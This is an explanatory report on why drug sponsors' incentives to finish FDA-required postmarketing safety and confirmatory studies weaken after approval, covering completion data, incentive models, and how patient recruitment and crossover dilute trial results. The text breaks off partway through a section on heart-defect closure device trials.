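# Why sponsors' incentives to finish safety studies collapse after market entry

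## What a postmarketing study is and how often it goes unfinished

A postmarketing study is a study of a medicine that its sponsor, the company that holds the approval, must carry out or has agreed to carry out after the medicine goes on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale, attaches such studies to nearly every new product. Of the 110 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells or organisms) that it approved between 2009 and 2012, 97 came with at least one study that the law required, according to Wallach, Luxkaranayagam and colleagues (2019), in *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. Sponsors finish many of these studies, but they finish others years late and never finish some.

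### Why approval comes before all the answers

The trials that support an approval are usually small and short, and some side effects emerge only once the drug is in general use, the physician Steven Woloshin of the Dartmouth Institute said in an interview carried by The Rheumatologist. A trial of five hundred patients will probably miss a harm that strikes one in five thousand, and a one-year trial cannot detect a harm that takes five years to develop. Requiring larger and longer trials would make patients with a serious illness wait years for a treatment that may well work, so the FDA approves the drug on the evidence it has and asks the sponsor to settle the remaining questions afterwards. Woloshin worried that the sooner a drug reaches the market, the more questions about its safety and best dose are still open.

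A postmarketing study is either a requirement, which a statute or regulation obliges the sponsor to conduct, or a commitment, which the sponsor agrees to in writing although no statute or regulation demands it. Wallach and colleagues note that before 2008 "commitment" covered both, and that sponsors agreed to about 90% of postmarketing studies between 1990 and 2004 without being legally required to conduct them. Kevin Fain of Johns Hopkins and his colleagues found that before Congress changed the law, drugmakers had not begun over a thousand studies, more than half of those the FDA expected (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2013). The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 let the agency order safety studies, set deadlines for them and fine sponsors that ignored the order. By 2011 the number of studies not yet begun had fallen to 775, or about 44%.

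Commitments matter less than their name suggests. Of the 331 that Wallach and colleagues found in approval letters from 2009 to 2012, only 33 were for new clinical trials, and most of the rest concerned such things as manufacturing and product quality. The hard questions about a drug mostly sit in the requirements. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*, an annual count that the agency owes the public by law, lists four grounds for imposing one:

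- to assess a serious risk, whether known, signalled by early data or merely possible;
- to study the drug in children, when its label does not adequately cover them;
- to verify the benefit of a drug that the FDA approved early on indirect evidence;
- to test in people, should an emergency ever allow it, a drug that the FDA approved on animal data because human trials would have been unethical or unfeasible.

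### Looking for harm and confirming benefit

Two of these grounds need keeping apart, because they lead to different kinds of work and leave different kinds of record.

A safety study looks for harm, but it can stall, as happened with Tavneos, a drug for a group of rare autoimmune diseases. FDA staff argued against approving the drug, partly because the manufacturer had supplied limited safety data. The agency approved it in 2021 but required a safety study lasting several years to evaluate side effects, including liver damage. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, reported that by the autumn of 2025 the study had enrolled 21 of its planned 300 patients. In the meantime, the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage with a possible or probable link to the drug.

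A confirmatory trial tests whether the drug helps at all. It is part of accelerated approval, a route that the FDA opened in 1992 for drugs that treat serious or life-threatening diseases and offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatment. The sponsor does not have to show before approval that patients live longer or feel better. It may rely on a surrogate endpoint, a stand-in measure such as tumour shrinkage, if that measure is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The sponsor must then run the confirmatory trial, typically while the drug is on sale, on a timetable agreed with the FDA. If the trial succeeds, the FDA changes the accelerated approval to a full one, which is called conversion. If the trial fails, the FDA can remove the drug, or one approved use of it, from the market, which is called withdrawal. A sponsor can also withdraw a product itself.

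The best data on unfinished studies concern confirmatory trials. Each has one main question, a planned completion date and a publicly visible outcome, either conversion to full approval or withdrawal. Safety studies range from animal toxicology work to large clinical trials, and the public record of them is thinner. The FDA's database lists a requirement for only a year after it is closed, and the approval letters that Wallach and colleagues examined often described a promised trial in a few dozen words, without the number of patients. Any explanation of why sponsors leave safety studies unfinished therefore has to draw partly on confirmatory trials, which test benefit and may go unfinished for different reasons.

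### How many studies go unfinished

The best-known estimate comes from Woloshin, Lisa Schwartz and their colleagues, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2017. They checked the status of the studies that the FDA had asked for in 2009 and 2010 (614 in all, according to MedShadow's *Required Postmarketing Studies For New Drugs*) five to six years later. Sponsors had completed 54%, another 25% were delayed or still running, and 20% had not started. One of the unstarted studies concerned Suboxone, a treatment for opioid dependence whose original trials had raised a question about heart trouble. The manufacturer had a year to submit a trial design and five years to complete the trial, but by July 2017 it had not submitted the design.

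The FDA objected in a reply the journal printed alongside the paper. *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies* (Mezher, 2017) reports the agency's complaint that Woloshin's team had lumped requirements together with commitments and had not allowed for justifiable delays. By the agency's own count, 88% of requirements were on schedule in 2015. The FDA also disputed the 20% figure because it combined studies not yet due to begin with others that sponsors had ended early or that the agency had released, meaning it had excused the sponsor from doing them. Some of the ended or released studies could have started and then stopped.

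Both sets of figures can be right. Woloshin's team counted the studies that had finished, while the FDA counted those that were on schedule, and a study with an eight-year timetable can be on schedule but unfinished in its sixth year. The two sides' figures for late studies were close. The Rheumatologist reported that 9% of the studies in the Woloshin data were delayed, and the FDA's 88% leaves 12% off schedule. The FDA's complaint about how the 20% was labeled is fair, but the label matters less to a patient or a doctor, because a study that the sponsor abandoned, or that the FDA excused, may leave the original question as open as one that never began.

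More recent FDA numbers support the same conclusion. On 30 September 2024, sponsors had 1,636 open requirements, and 70% were on schedule. The share behind schedule varied considerably by type.

| Ground for the requirement | Open | Off schedule | Share off schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approval (confirmatory trials) | 113 | 19 | 17% |
| Serious risk (safety studies) | 885 | 218 | 25% |
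| Studies in children | 620 | 252 | 41% |
| Approval on animal data | 18 | 0 | 0% |

The 70% can mislead because it includes 616 studies that had not begun and were not yet due to. Of the remaining 1,020, 489, or nearly half, were behind schedule. That figure overstates the delays, because a study leaves the list of open requirements once the FDA accepts its final report, so slow studies accumulate. When the FDA extends the deadline for a study in children, the count uses the new date, so the 41% in the paediatric row consists of studies that are late even after any extension. Craven (2024), in *Study*, reported a similar picture for drugs approved between 2015 and 2021. Among those with paediatric requirements, 53% still had studies running after a median of 5.6 years.

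Following a single year's requirements avoids most of these problems. Of the 316 that the FDA set in fiscal year 2018, sponsors had fulfilled 112, or 35%, by September 2024. Another 75 were late, and the FDA had released 64. The rest were on schedule, including some with a final report awaiting the agency's decision. If one adds the 100 commitments from the same year and counts every study with a submitted final report, the share comes to just under half. That is roughly comparable to Woloshin's 54% and gives no sign that completion improved in the decade between. Of the 237 requirements that the FDA closed during fiscal 2024, it released 62, about a quarter, because the study was no longer feasible or the product had left the market.

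The standard count for confirmatory trials comes from *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG). The inspectors began their work after the FDA's disputed approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2021. They reviewed all 278 accelerated approvals that the FDA's main drug centre had granted from 1992 to the end of 2021, and checked the status of the trials as of May 2022. Trials were incomplete for 104 of the approvals. Most of these were not overdue, but 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date, and four had trials between five and nearly twelve years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on the 18 drugs behind those 35 approvals. Sponsors or the FDA had withdrawn 13% of all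 accelerated approvals, half of them since January 2021. *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty* (2026), a conference paper, found that overdue confirmatory trials were still common in January 2026, for uses ranging from a rare sarcoma with about 334 eligible patients to a form of lung cancer with more than 33,000.

A study published in July 2026 by Maximilian Siebert of the Harvard-MIT Center for Regulatory Science and his colleagues found much more encouraging results. It covered 370 drugs that the FDA approved from 2016 to 2023. Fifty-nine of the drugs had a total of 88 postmarketing trials of safety or efficacy, and sponsors had completed 76 of the trials (86%) by the end of 2023, according to *Study* (Al-Faruque, 2026). They had published results for 67 of the 76. The publication rate was lower for safety trials (75%) than for efficacy trials (94%).

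The 86% and 54% figures seem to differ mostly because they describe different parts of the same system. Siebert's team looked at 88 clinical trials that the FDA had attached at the moment of approval, and left out animal work, laboratory studies and whatever the agency ordered later. Those trials span eight years of approvals and can only be a small portion of what sponsors owed, since the FDA has set an average of 299 requirements a year since fiscal 2018. The team's cut-off also suggests that many of the trials were short or already under way, because a trial tied to a 2022 approval had less than two years to finish. The 86% is good evidence that sponsors complete a certain kind of well-defined trial, but it can't be applied to postmarketing studies as a whole.

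"Collapse" is too strong a word for the typical sponsor, because many finish their studies and much of the unfinished work is not yet due. But sponsors seem to do this work in large part because they have to. *Study Finds Few Voluntary Postapproval Trials for First Approved Indication* (Mezher, 2019) reports that drugmakers rarely study a new drug further in its first approved use when the FDA attaches no requirement or commitment. Sponsors also meet their obligations better for some products than for others. In 2024, sponsors of conventional drugs were behind on 49% of their open paediatric requirements, compared with 12% for sponsors of biologics. Confirmatory trials, on which the approval itself depends, were late less often than safety studies, though the inspectors found four approvals whose trials were more than five years overdue.

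We need to explain why the incentive to finish weakens after sales begin, and for which products. There are four possible causes: the sponsor already has the revenue that approval was meant to bring, patients have little reason to join a trial of a drug their doctor can prescribe, the sponsor could lose its market if the result is bad, and regulators seldom remove a drug that people are taking.

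## What changes for the sponsor once sales begin

Before approval, a company earns nothing from a drug until its trials succeed. After approval, the company earns money from the drug even if it leaves a further trial unfinished, and finishing that trial could increase the income or end it.

### The sponsor's choice before and after approval

Let V be the profit that the sponsor still expects from selling the drug, c the cost of the trial and p the chance of a good result. Before approval, a sponsor that skips the trial gets nothing. A sponsor that runs it pays c and gains V with probability p, so the trial is worth running when

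pV > c

If V is $2,000 million and c is $60 million, the sponsor gains from the trial as long as its chance of success is above 3%. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

After approval, a sponsor that leaves the trial unfinished still has a drug to sell. It loses the drug only if the regulator withdraws it, and the probability of that, as the sponsor sees it, is the removal threat, q. Not finishing is therefore worth (1 − q)V. Finishing costs c. If every failed trial leads to withdrawal, the sponsor keeps V with probability p, and a good result may also bring some extra profit, g, perhaps because more doctors prescribe the drug. Finishing is then worth p(V + g) − c, which is at least as much as not finishing when

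q ≥ (1 − p) + (c − pg)/V

The first term, 1 − p, is the risk that the sponsor's own trial takes the drug off the market. The second is the cost of the trial, less the expected extra profit, as a share of V, the profits at stake. With p at 0.7 and no extra profit, the threat of removal has to be at least 33% for the trial to be worth finishing. Thirty of those points come from the risk of failure and three from the cost of the trial. For a weaker drug, with p at 0.4, the threshold is 63%. If a good result brings an extra $200 million in profit, the threshold for the stronger drug drops to 26%. If the sponsor saw no threat of removal, the extra profit would have to be about $940 million, nearly half of V, for the trial to be worth finishing.

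A p of 0.7 is reasonable for an average cancer drug. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 cancer uses that the FDA had approved early between 2013 and 2017. About three-quarters of those no longer in testing had ended in conversion. But conversion is easier to get than proof that patients do better, and 19 of the 46 had not improved survival or quality of life in their confirmatory trials.

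Regulators do not always withdraw a drug after a failed trial. If they do so only with probability r, the sponsor has less to fear from a bad result, and the condition becomes

q ≥ (1 − p)r + (c − pg)/V

| Illustrative drug | Threat needed if failure always means withdrawal (r = 1) | Threat needed if it does so half the time (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.7, no extra profit | 33% | 18% |
| p = 0.4, no extra profit | 63% | 33% |
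| p = 0.7, extra profit of $200 million | 26% | 11% |

A low r therefore makes it easier to get the trial finished, but it also makes the finished trial less useful, since a drug that failed may stay on sale. When r is low, q is probably low too, because a regulator that hesitates to remove a drug after a bad result will hesitate even more when there is no result. The gap between r and q matters most. If the regulator treated a missing result exactly like a bad one, q would equal r and the condition would reduce to p(rV + g) ≥ c. Even with r at 0.5, the sponsor of the stronger drug would then be willing to pay up to $700 million for the trial.

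A bad result can also reduce a drug's sales even if the drug isn't withdrawn. Use of the cancer drug atezolizumab among patients with breast cancer was rising before a negative trial appeared and fell afterwards, according to The ASCO Post's *Patterns in Oncology Drug Use After Accelerated Approval Is Withdrawn*. Doctors could still prescribe it during the decline. For the sponsor, r should include such losses, which makes it higher than the probability of withdrawal alone.

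The closest published model comes from Xu, Zhao and Petruzzi (2020), in *Inducing Compliance with Post-Market Studies for Drugs under FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*. In it, the regulator sets a deadline, and the sponsor decides how much effort to put into recruiting patients. A failed trial removes the drug at once, whereas a missed deadline only starts a withdrawal process. How long that process takes is unpredictable, because patients and doctors resist it and the regulator has to show that the sponsor was not diligent. Xu and colleagues found that faster withdrawal and a better chance of success can substitute for each other. The same is true in the inequality above, where ten extra points on q have the same effect as ten extra points on p if g is zero.

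They also found that a deadline works only within a certain range. If it is too short, the sponsor judges the trial too expensive to attempt, and if it is too long, the patent has nearly expired by the time a good result could pay off. They propose charging a lower fee to sponsors that accept an earlier deadline. They tested this on data for ProAmatine, a drug for low blood pressure, assuming an 85% chance of success and a withdrawal process that takes two years on average. The likelihood that the sponsor would carry out the study rose to 66%, from 35% when the regulator could not enforce withdrawal.

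The same calculation applies to safety studies, with different numbers. The FDA has already accepted that the drug works, so there is usually no conversion to win and g is close to zero. A bad finding may lead to a warning on the label and leave the drug on sale, so r is lower. But q is probably low too, because the penalty Congress attached to these studies in 2007 was a fine. With p at 0.9 and r at 0.2, the sponsor in the example would finish the study if it saw a removal threat of only 5%, and most of that 5% reflects the cost of the study. On this view, sponsors neglect many safety studies more because they face little penalty than because they fear the result. In the FDA's count for 2024, safety studies were behind schedule more often than confirmatory trials, which fits this view, but the two kinds of study differ in too many other ways for the comparison to settle the matter.

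### What a year's delay is worth

A sponsor can gain by delaying a trial as well as by abandoning it. Suppose that the $2,000 million arrives evenly over ten years, that interest is ignored, and that the trial produces its result immediately. A sponsor with p at 0.7 that runs the trial now expects 0.7 × 2,000 − 60, or $1,340 million. If it waits a year, it first collects $200 million and then expects 0.7 × 1,800 − 60, for a total of $1,400 million.

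The difference of $60 million is one year's profit multiplied by the 30% chance that the trial would have ended sales. In this example, it equals the cost of the trial. For the weaker drug, a year's delay is worth $120 million. A reward for success would reduce the gain from delay, because waiting also postpones the reward. If conversion brought an extra $200 million over the ten years, the stronger drug's gain from a year's delay would fall to $46 million.

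Preventing a year's delay takes a much smaller threat than preventing outright refusal. A 5% chance of losing the drug during that year would cancel the gain from delaying for the stronger drug, and an 18% chance would do so for the weaker one. But the regulator has to maintain the threat, because the sponsor faces much the same choice every year.

### What the regulator can still grant or withhold

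Approval is the most valuable thing the FDA can give a sponsor, and after granting it the agency has little of similar value left to offer. The FDA does not set drug prices, and public money does not usually pay for late-stage trials. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, spent only about 3% of its research budget on clinical tests of the drugs approved between 2010 and 2019, according to figures cited in *Conditional and Lenient Drug Approvals* (Xu, Lopomo and colleagues, 2025).

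In an accelerated approval, the FDA gives the sponsor most of its market before the evidence arrives, rather than after it as in an ordinary approval. The FDA's remaining leverage is conversion to full approval, which is worth g to the sponsor, and the threat of withdrawal, which is worth q times V. If both are small, the sponsor has little financial reason to finish the study.

ProAmatine, which reached the market through accelerated approval in 1996, shows that offering a manufacturer a reward after approval may do little to get a required study finished. Xu, Zhao and Petruzzi report that the FDA later offered the drug's manufacturer a three-year patent extension for completing the study, but that it was still unfinished two decades after approval. They also cite a Government Accountability Office review of 90 drugs with accelerated approval, which found that sponsors had not completed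 36% of the required studies by 2009. Half of those unfinished studies had taken an average of five and a half years to begin.

In late 2022, Congress passed a law that lets the FDA refuse accelerated approval until the confirmatory trial is under way (the agency's 2025 draft guidance explains what counts) and requires sponsors to report their progress every 180 days. The law restores some of the FDA's leverage over starting the trial but does less to get it finished, because a sponsor with a drug on sale and a half-enrolled trial still decides how hard to work at completing it.

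Whether many sponsors exploit this position is disputed. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) interviewed drug companies, insurers, patient groups and former regulators for *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, a paper for a US institute that assesses the value of medicines. Insurers suspected some manufacturers of holding back results that would show their drug did not work. Manufacturers acknowledged the incentive but said the vast majority of companies act in good faith. The calculation above does not resolve this dispute, because it shows only what a company would gain by delaying. Some companies will finish a trial anyway, because the law requires it or their own scientists expect it.

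### Early sales as payment for the trial

Paying sponsors before they finish their studies can help fund those studies. In 2024, the head of the FDA centre responsible for gene therapies and vaccines said that many start-ups could not fund a three- or four-year study without revenue. Stealth BioTherapeutics, for example, makes a drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic disorder with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States. It laid off 30% of its staff when the FDA rejected its application. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the company had planned to fund its confirmatory trials by selling a voucher it expected to receive with approval, which would have conflicted with the new rule that trials begin before approval. The FDA later granted accelerated approval, with enrolment to begin in early 2026.

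Xu, Lopomo and their two co-authors at Duke University set out a model in which early sales pay for the trial without destroying the reason to finish it. The regulator and the firm in their model agree on how likely the drug is to work, but only the firm knows what the trial will cost. The regulator makes a public offer with two parts. The firm may sell to a share a of the market while the trial runs, and it will receive final approval if the drug's measured efficacy reaches a stated threshold. A firm that declines the trial gets no sales. The firm accepts if

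a + (λ₀ + λ₁a) × P ≥ c

where P is the probability of final approval and the unit of money is the profit from selling to the whole market during the trial. The term λ₀ is the later profit that the drug would earn without early sales. The term λ₁ is the addition to later profit that comes from letting doctors and patients get to know the drug sooner. Early access therefore helps the firm twice, but everything the firm earns after the trial still depends on the result.

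One analysis estimates the effect of early sales using avelumab, a cancer drug that received accelerated approval in 2017 and full approval in 2023. Its estimates imply a profit of about $280 million over four years of testing and about $1 billion afterwards. Without early sales, the later profit would be about $730 million. If the trial cost $631 million, the highest figure in the analysis, a firm that had to wait for final approval would need about an 86% chance of success to break even, while a firm with early sales would need about 35%. Early sales therefore make some trials worthwhile that no company would otherwise run. For one drug with a middling outlook, the analysis puts the benefit to society at $270 million with early access, compared with $187 million under the ordinary rules.

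Xu, Lopomo and colleagues also found that a regulator may do well to promise a final threshold somewhat lower than the one it would choose after seeing the results. This leniency, as they call it, has a downside for society, because some of the drugs that pass will not be worth their price, but it can persuade a firm to test a drug that is unlikely to succeed. In their estimates, most of the benefit came from early access, and leniency mattered mainly for drugs with a poor outlook.

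The result depends on assumptions that often don't hold in practice. The most important is that a firm that does not test earns nothing, so q is 1 in the earlier inequality. A drug that misses the threshold also leaves the market, so r is 1. With both values at 1 and no extra profit, the condition for finishing is pV ≥ c, as it was before approval, and early sales only make it easier to meet. In practice, sponsors have sold drugs for years with the trial unfinished. The model also assumes that results arrive on a fixed date, so the regulator never has to deal with a trial that recruits slowly, and that the regulator keeps every promise, including a promise to remove a drug that patients have come to rely on.

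The authors also assume that the sponsor knows no more than the regulator about whether the drug works. If a sponsor privately suspects that its drug is weak, its own estimate of p is lower than the regulator's, and a threat that looks sufficient will not be enough. The authors argue that sponsors' complaints about recruitment were often a convenient excuse, and they expect the 2022 law to reduce the share of late trials. Their model is best read as describing what accelerated approval could achieve with credible enforcement.

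### Whether a good result raises profits

Much of the argument depends on the size of g, the increase in profit from conversion. If g were large, sponsors would hurry to finish their trials regardless of what the regulator did. Frank, Shahzad and Emanuel (2022), in *Accelerated Approval Of Cancer Drugs*, examined whether prices rose after conversion. They reasoned that a confirmatory trial reduces doubt about a drug, so buyers should be willing to pay more after a good result.

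The team studied 16 cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval and that Medicare began to cover between 2012 and 2018 under the part of the program that pays for drugs given by doctors. Of the drugs' 39 approved uses, 16 had full approval by June 2021, 19 still had trials under way and four had left the market. The team compared average sales prices before and after trial results, allowing for changes over time and for lasting differences between drugs. Prices rose by an average of 0.65% after a good result, which was not statistically significant, and fell after a bad one. Craven reported that the team concluded companies therefore have "very little incentive" to conduct the trials.

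An increase of 0.65% would hardly affect the sponsor in the worked example. Applied to all of V, it comes to $13 million and lowers the necessary removal threat from 33% to about 32.5%. The increase may be small partly because prices start so high. A third of the drugs cost more than $65,000 for 28 days of treatment. The study's author said in AIS Health's *Accelerated Approval Prices Are Unrelated to Clinical Value, Study Says* that the market ends up "overpaying at the beginning".

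The study is a limited measure of g. Sixteen drugs is a small sample, and a drug with several uses generally has one price, so confirming one use may barely affect it. Medicare's payment rules also limit price changes in either direction. Most importantly, profit depends on sales volume as well as price. Xu, Zhao and Petruzzi assume that conversion raises both, because the label no longer has to warn that the benefit is unproven. In one of their numerical illustrations, annual profit nearly doubles, from 19.8 to 37 units. If that were typical, the sponsor of the stronger drug in the example would finish its trial without any threat.

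Spending data are consistent with conversion increasing sales volume, but they don't prove that it does. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* covers 38 drugs that received accelerated approval from 2012 to 2017. Medicare and Medicaid spent nearly $68 billion on them through 2020, including $51 billion after conversion. But drug sales usually grow for several years after launch, and the drugs that convert are better on average. Much of the $51 billion might have been spent even without the trials, provided that the drugs stayed on sale.

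The same programmes also pay when the trial is late. The $18 billion that HHS OIG found for 2018 to 2021 averages about $250 million a year for each of the 18 drugs with overdue trials. The inspectors counted only claims whose diagnosis matched the use with accelerated approval, so the figure excludes sales for a drug's other, proven uses. It also excludes payments by private insurers. However, it is revenue, not profit, and some of it came in before the trials fell behind. A profit of $200 million a year, as in the worked example, is therefore somewhat high for an average drug in this group but possible for those with larger sales.

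For drugs that later proved not to work, the sums may be much smaller. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that Medicare spent $224 million between 2017 and 2019 on the withdrawn uses of ten cancer drugs. That is about $7 million a year for each drug, so a year's delay is worth little to a large company. V in the inequality should be the profit from the use under test, which can be a small part of the total for a drug with many approved uses.

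Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* that about 179,000 Medicare patients received a cancer drug between its accelerated approval and the final decision on it, or the end of 2020 if there was none. Seventeen per cent of them received it for a use that the sponsor or the FDA later withdrew. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion. Patients gained an estimated 76,000 years of life, but three approvals accounted for more than two-thirds of the gain. Sponsors of the other drugs also received revenue before any final decision, and over half of the patients took drugs for uses with no demonstrated survival benefit.

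### Trials that begin before approval

If approval uses up the regulator's leverage, sponsors that have already started the confirmatory trial by then should reach a result sooner. FDA data on cancer drugs show this pattern. Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports that conversion to regular approval took an average of three years when the trial was under way at the time of accelerated approval, and 4.9 years when it started later. The difference is larger for drugs whose approval was withdrawn. *The On- and Off-Ramps of Oncology Accelerated Approval* (Fashoyin-Aje, Mehta and colleagues, 2022), written by FDA officials, reports a median time to withdrawal of 3.8 years with a trial under way and 7.3 years without one.

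Part of the difference in these comparisons arises because conversion time is measured from approval. A five-year trial that began two years before approval ends three years after it, two years sooner than a trial of the same length that began on the day of approval. Conversion times would therefore differ by about two years even if both sponsors were equally diligent, so these comparisons do not show that an early start makes a sponsor work harder.

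Sponsors also choose when to start their trials, and that choice isn't random. Trials that measure survival are expensive, and companies want evidence from smaller studies that a drug is promising before they pay for one, as Julie Gralow of the American Society of Clinical Oncology said in CenterWatch's *New Trial Designs Needed to Make Accelerated Approval Work, FDA Leaders Say*. Sponsors that started early may therefore have had better drugs or larger budgets, and their trials might have finished sooner anyway.

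*Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval* (2025) reports that the median time to conversion for cancer drugs fell from 4.3 years for 1992–2013 to 2.3 years for 2014–2024, and the time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 to 3.2 years. If early starts also became more common over those years, part of the apparent benefit of starting early had other causes, such as closer supervision by the FDA. Both measures leave out drugs that have been neither converted nor withdrawn, including those with the slowest trials.

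The three-and-a-half-year gap in withdrawals is harder to explain by a head start. It fits the calculation of what delay is worth, in which the sponsor of a weak drug gains most from waiting. But the gap rests on few cases, since sponsors and the FDA had withdrawn only 21 of the more than 172 cancer uses approved in this way over the previous decade, and it includes the time the FDA took to act on a bad result. A late start also makes recruitment harder as well as reducing leverage, so even if starting early were proven to have an effect, it would be unclear whether easier recruitment or greater leverage was responsible.

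The 2022 law should provide a better test because it pushes sponsors to start studies early, whatever they think of their drug. Conversion takes about three years in the better cases, so the first drugs approved under the law are only now reaching the point where a difference could show.

### Incentives that survive approval

Many sponsors do finish their studies, and the threat of withdrawal is not their only reason. The strongest remaining incentive is probably the chance of a wider market. A company often gets accelerated approval of a cancer drug for patients who have run out of other treatments, and can then run the confirmatory trial in patients at an earlier stage of the disease. CenterWatch reported that the FDA's cancer officials recommended a version of this in 2022, in which a small study in patients without alternatives runs alongside a randomised trial in patients who have had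 less treatment. A good result in the randomised trial could confirm the first use and win approval for another. In that case g is a whole new market, and the price study would miss most of it. This incentive is absent for a drug that treats a rare genetic disease with a single group of patients.

Insurers can raise g by demanding proof before they pay. Independence Blue Cross, a US health insurer, said it would not cover drugs with accelerated approval for their first 18 months. Medicare went further and covered the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab and others of its kind only for patients who took part in a study. But such pressure is uncommon. Three analyses that Kaltenboeck and colleagues reviewed found that insurers' restrictions depend mostly on a drug's price, and hardly on whether the FDA approved it through a faster route. Several manufacturers told Kaltenboeck's team they doubted that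 more evidence would improve coverage, which gives them less reason to produce it.

Frank and colleagues proposed that Medicare pay more for drugs whose trials are complete. A discount before conversion would work in much the same way. If the sponsor in the worked example had to give up 10% of its profits until the trial succeeded, the necessary removal threat would fall from 33% to about 26%. Critics object that manufacturers can raise list prices to offset a discount, that small companies need the early revenue to pay for the trial, and that the scheme penalises a company that completes its trial honestly and gets a bad result. The last objection is weaker than it seems, because any reward for success, including approval itself, leaves unsuccessful companies worse off by comparison.

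Competition can also give a sponsor an incentive to prove its drug's benefit, since doctors choosing between two drugs for the same condition have reason to prefer the one shown to prolong life. This incentive is weakest for rare-disease drugs, which Xu, Lopomo and colleagues found made up more than 80% of the new drugs granted accelerated approval between 2015 and 2024. Such drugs typically face no competition at launch, and US law protects them from it for seven years. Even after that, the market is often too small to attract a second company.

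A reputation for keeping its word may matter less than one might expect to a sponsor that plans to bring more drugs to the FDA. One example is Sarepta Therapeutics, which makes drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease in boys. The FDA gave Sarepta's first drug accelerated approval in 2016, with trial results due in 2020. The trial did not start until 2020, and the agency extended the deadline to 2024. In the meantime, it granted accelerated approval to three more of the company's drugs, according to the National Center for Health Research, a group that has urged the FDA to enforce these requirements. In November 2025, Sarepta published confirmatory results for two of its drugs. After 96 weeks, patients who took them showed no statistically significant advantage over patients on placebo in climbing stairs, but the company said it would still apply for full approval.

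## Recruiting patients when the drug is already on sale

Even a sponsor that wants to finish its trial has more trouble finding patients after approval. Before approval, someone who wants a new drug can usually get it only by joining a trial, but afterwards a doctor can prescribe it.

### Why patients and doctors lose interest

Most confirmatory trials compare patients who get the drug with a control group who get a placebo or the existing treatment. Investigators assign patients to a group by chance. This randomisation makes the groups alike at the start, so a later difference between them probably comes from the drug. It also gives a patient who joins a trial with two equal groups a 50% chance of going without the drug. If her doctor can prescribe it and her insurer will pay, the trial offers her little except closer monitoring and the chance to help future patients. A patient without insurance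 may have more reason to join, since trials normally supply the drug free.

Trials also depend on doctors to refer patients. A doctor can in good conscience let a trial assign a patient's treatment at random only while she is unsure which treatment is better, which researchers call equipoise. Accelerated approval is supposed to leave that question open. But a doctor who has prescribed the drug for two years and seen some patients improve may feel she already knows the answer.

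As referrals fall, enrolment slows. Patients in the control group can quit the trial to get the drug, or stay in it and get the drug from another doctor. Taking the other group's treatment is called crossover. Some trials allow it on purpose, for example by offering the drug to control patients whose cancer has grown, because this makes more people willing to join.

### What crossover does to the result

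Suppose 10% of patients have a stroke within two years if they don't take a certain drug, and 5% have one if they take it. A trial with 430 patients in each group would have about an 80% chance of detecting that difference. This chance is called the trial's statistical power.

Now suppose that 30% of the control group get the drug elsewhere at the start and benefit fully from it. The control group's stroke rate becomes

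0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 5% = 8.5%

The difference between the groups falls from 5 percentage points to 3.5, although the drug works as well as it did before. If a share x of the control group crosses over at the outset, then

measured difference = (1 − x) × true difference

| Control patients who cross over | Measured difference | Power with 430 per group | Power with 215 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 points | 80% | 51% |
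| 30% | 3.5 points | 54% | 31% |
| 50% | 2.5 points | 33% | 19% |

Slow enrolment and crossover compound each other. If a trial recruits only half its planned patients and 30% of its controls start taking the drug, it will fail about two times in three to detect a drug that halves the risk of stroke. To restore 80% power with that much crossover, the investigators would need about 800 patients in each group instead of 430.

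These figures assume an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts each patient in the group she was randomly assigned to, whatever she later took. Moving the control patients who took the drug into the drug group would make the effect look larger again, but the two groups would no longer be comparable, because people who seek out a drug differ from people who don't.

Patients who leave the trial altogether cause a different problem. Suppose the control group has 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have a 30% risk of stroke and 800 have a 5% risk. Together they would have 100 strokes, or 10%. If half of the high-risk patients leave at the start to get the drug, the remaining 900 have 70 strokes, or 7.8%. The drug then seems to prevent fewer strokes than it does. Recruiting more patients will not correct the error if the new ones leave in the same way.

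In a confirmatory trial, a sponsor has reason to keep control patients from taking the drug, because a diluted comparison can make a good drug look useless. In a safety study, control patients who take the drug suffer its side effects too, so the difference in harm between the groups shrinks by the same factor as the difference in benefit. A sponsor that hopes the study will find no harm loses little when this happens.

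### Heart-defect closure devices

The best-documented case of this problem involves a medical device. About a quarter of adults have a patent foramen ovale (PFO), a small flap-like opening between the upper chambers of the heart that normally closes after birth. It is usually harmless, but a blood clot can pass through it, travel to the brain and cause a stroke. From the 1990s, cardiologists could close the opening with an implant delivered through a vein. Nobody knew whether this prevented a second stroke better than blood-thinning drugs, so several manufacturers began randomised trials.

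Patients could have the procedure without joining the trials. Cardiologists could use implants that the FDA had approved for a different heart defect, a practice called off-label use. Between 2002 and 2006, they could also use PFO implants under a humanitarian device exemption, a limited approval for devices that few patients need.

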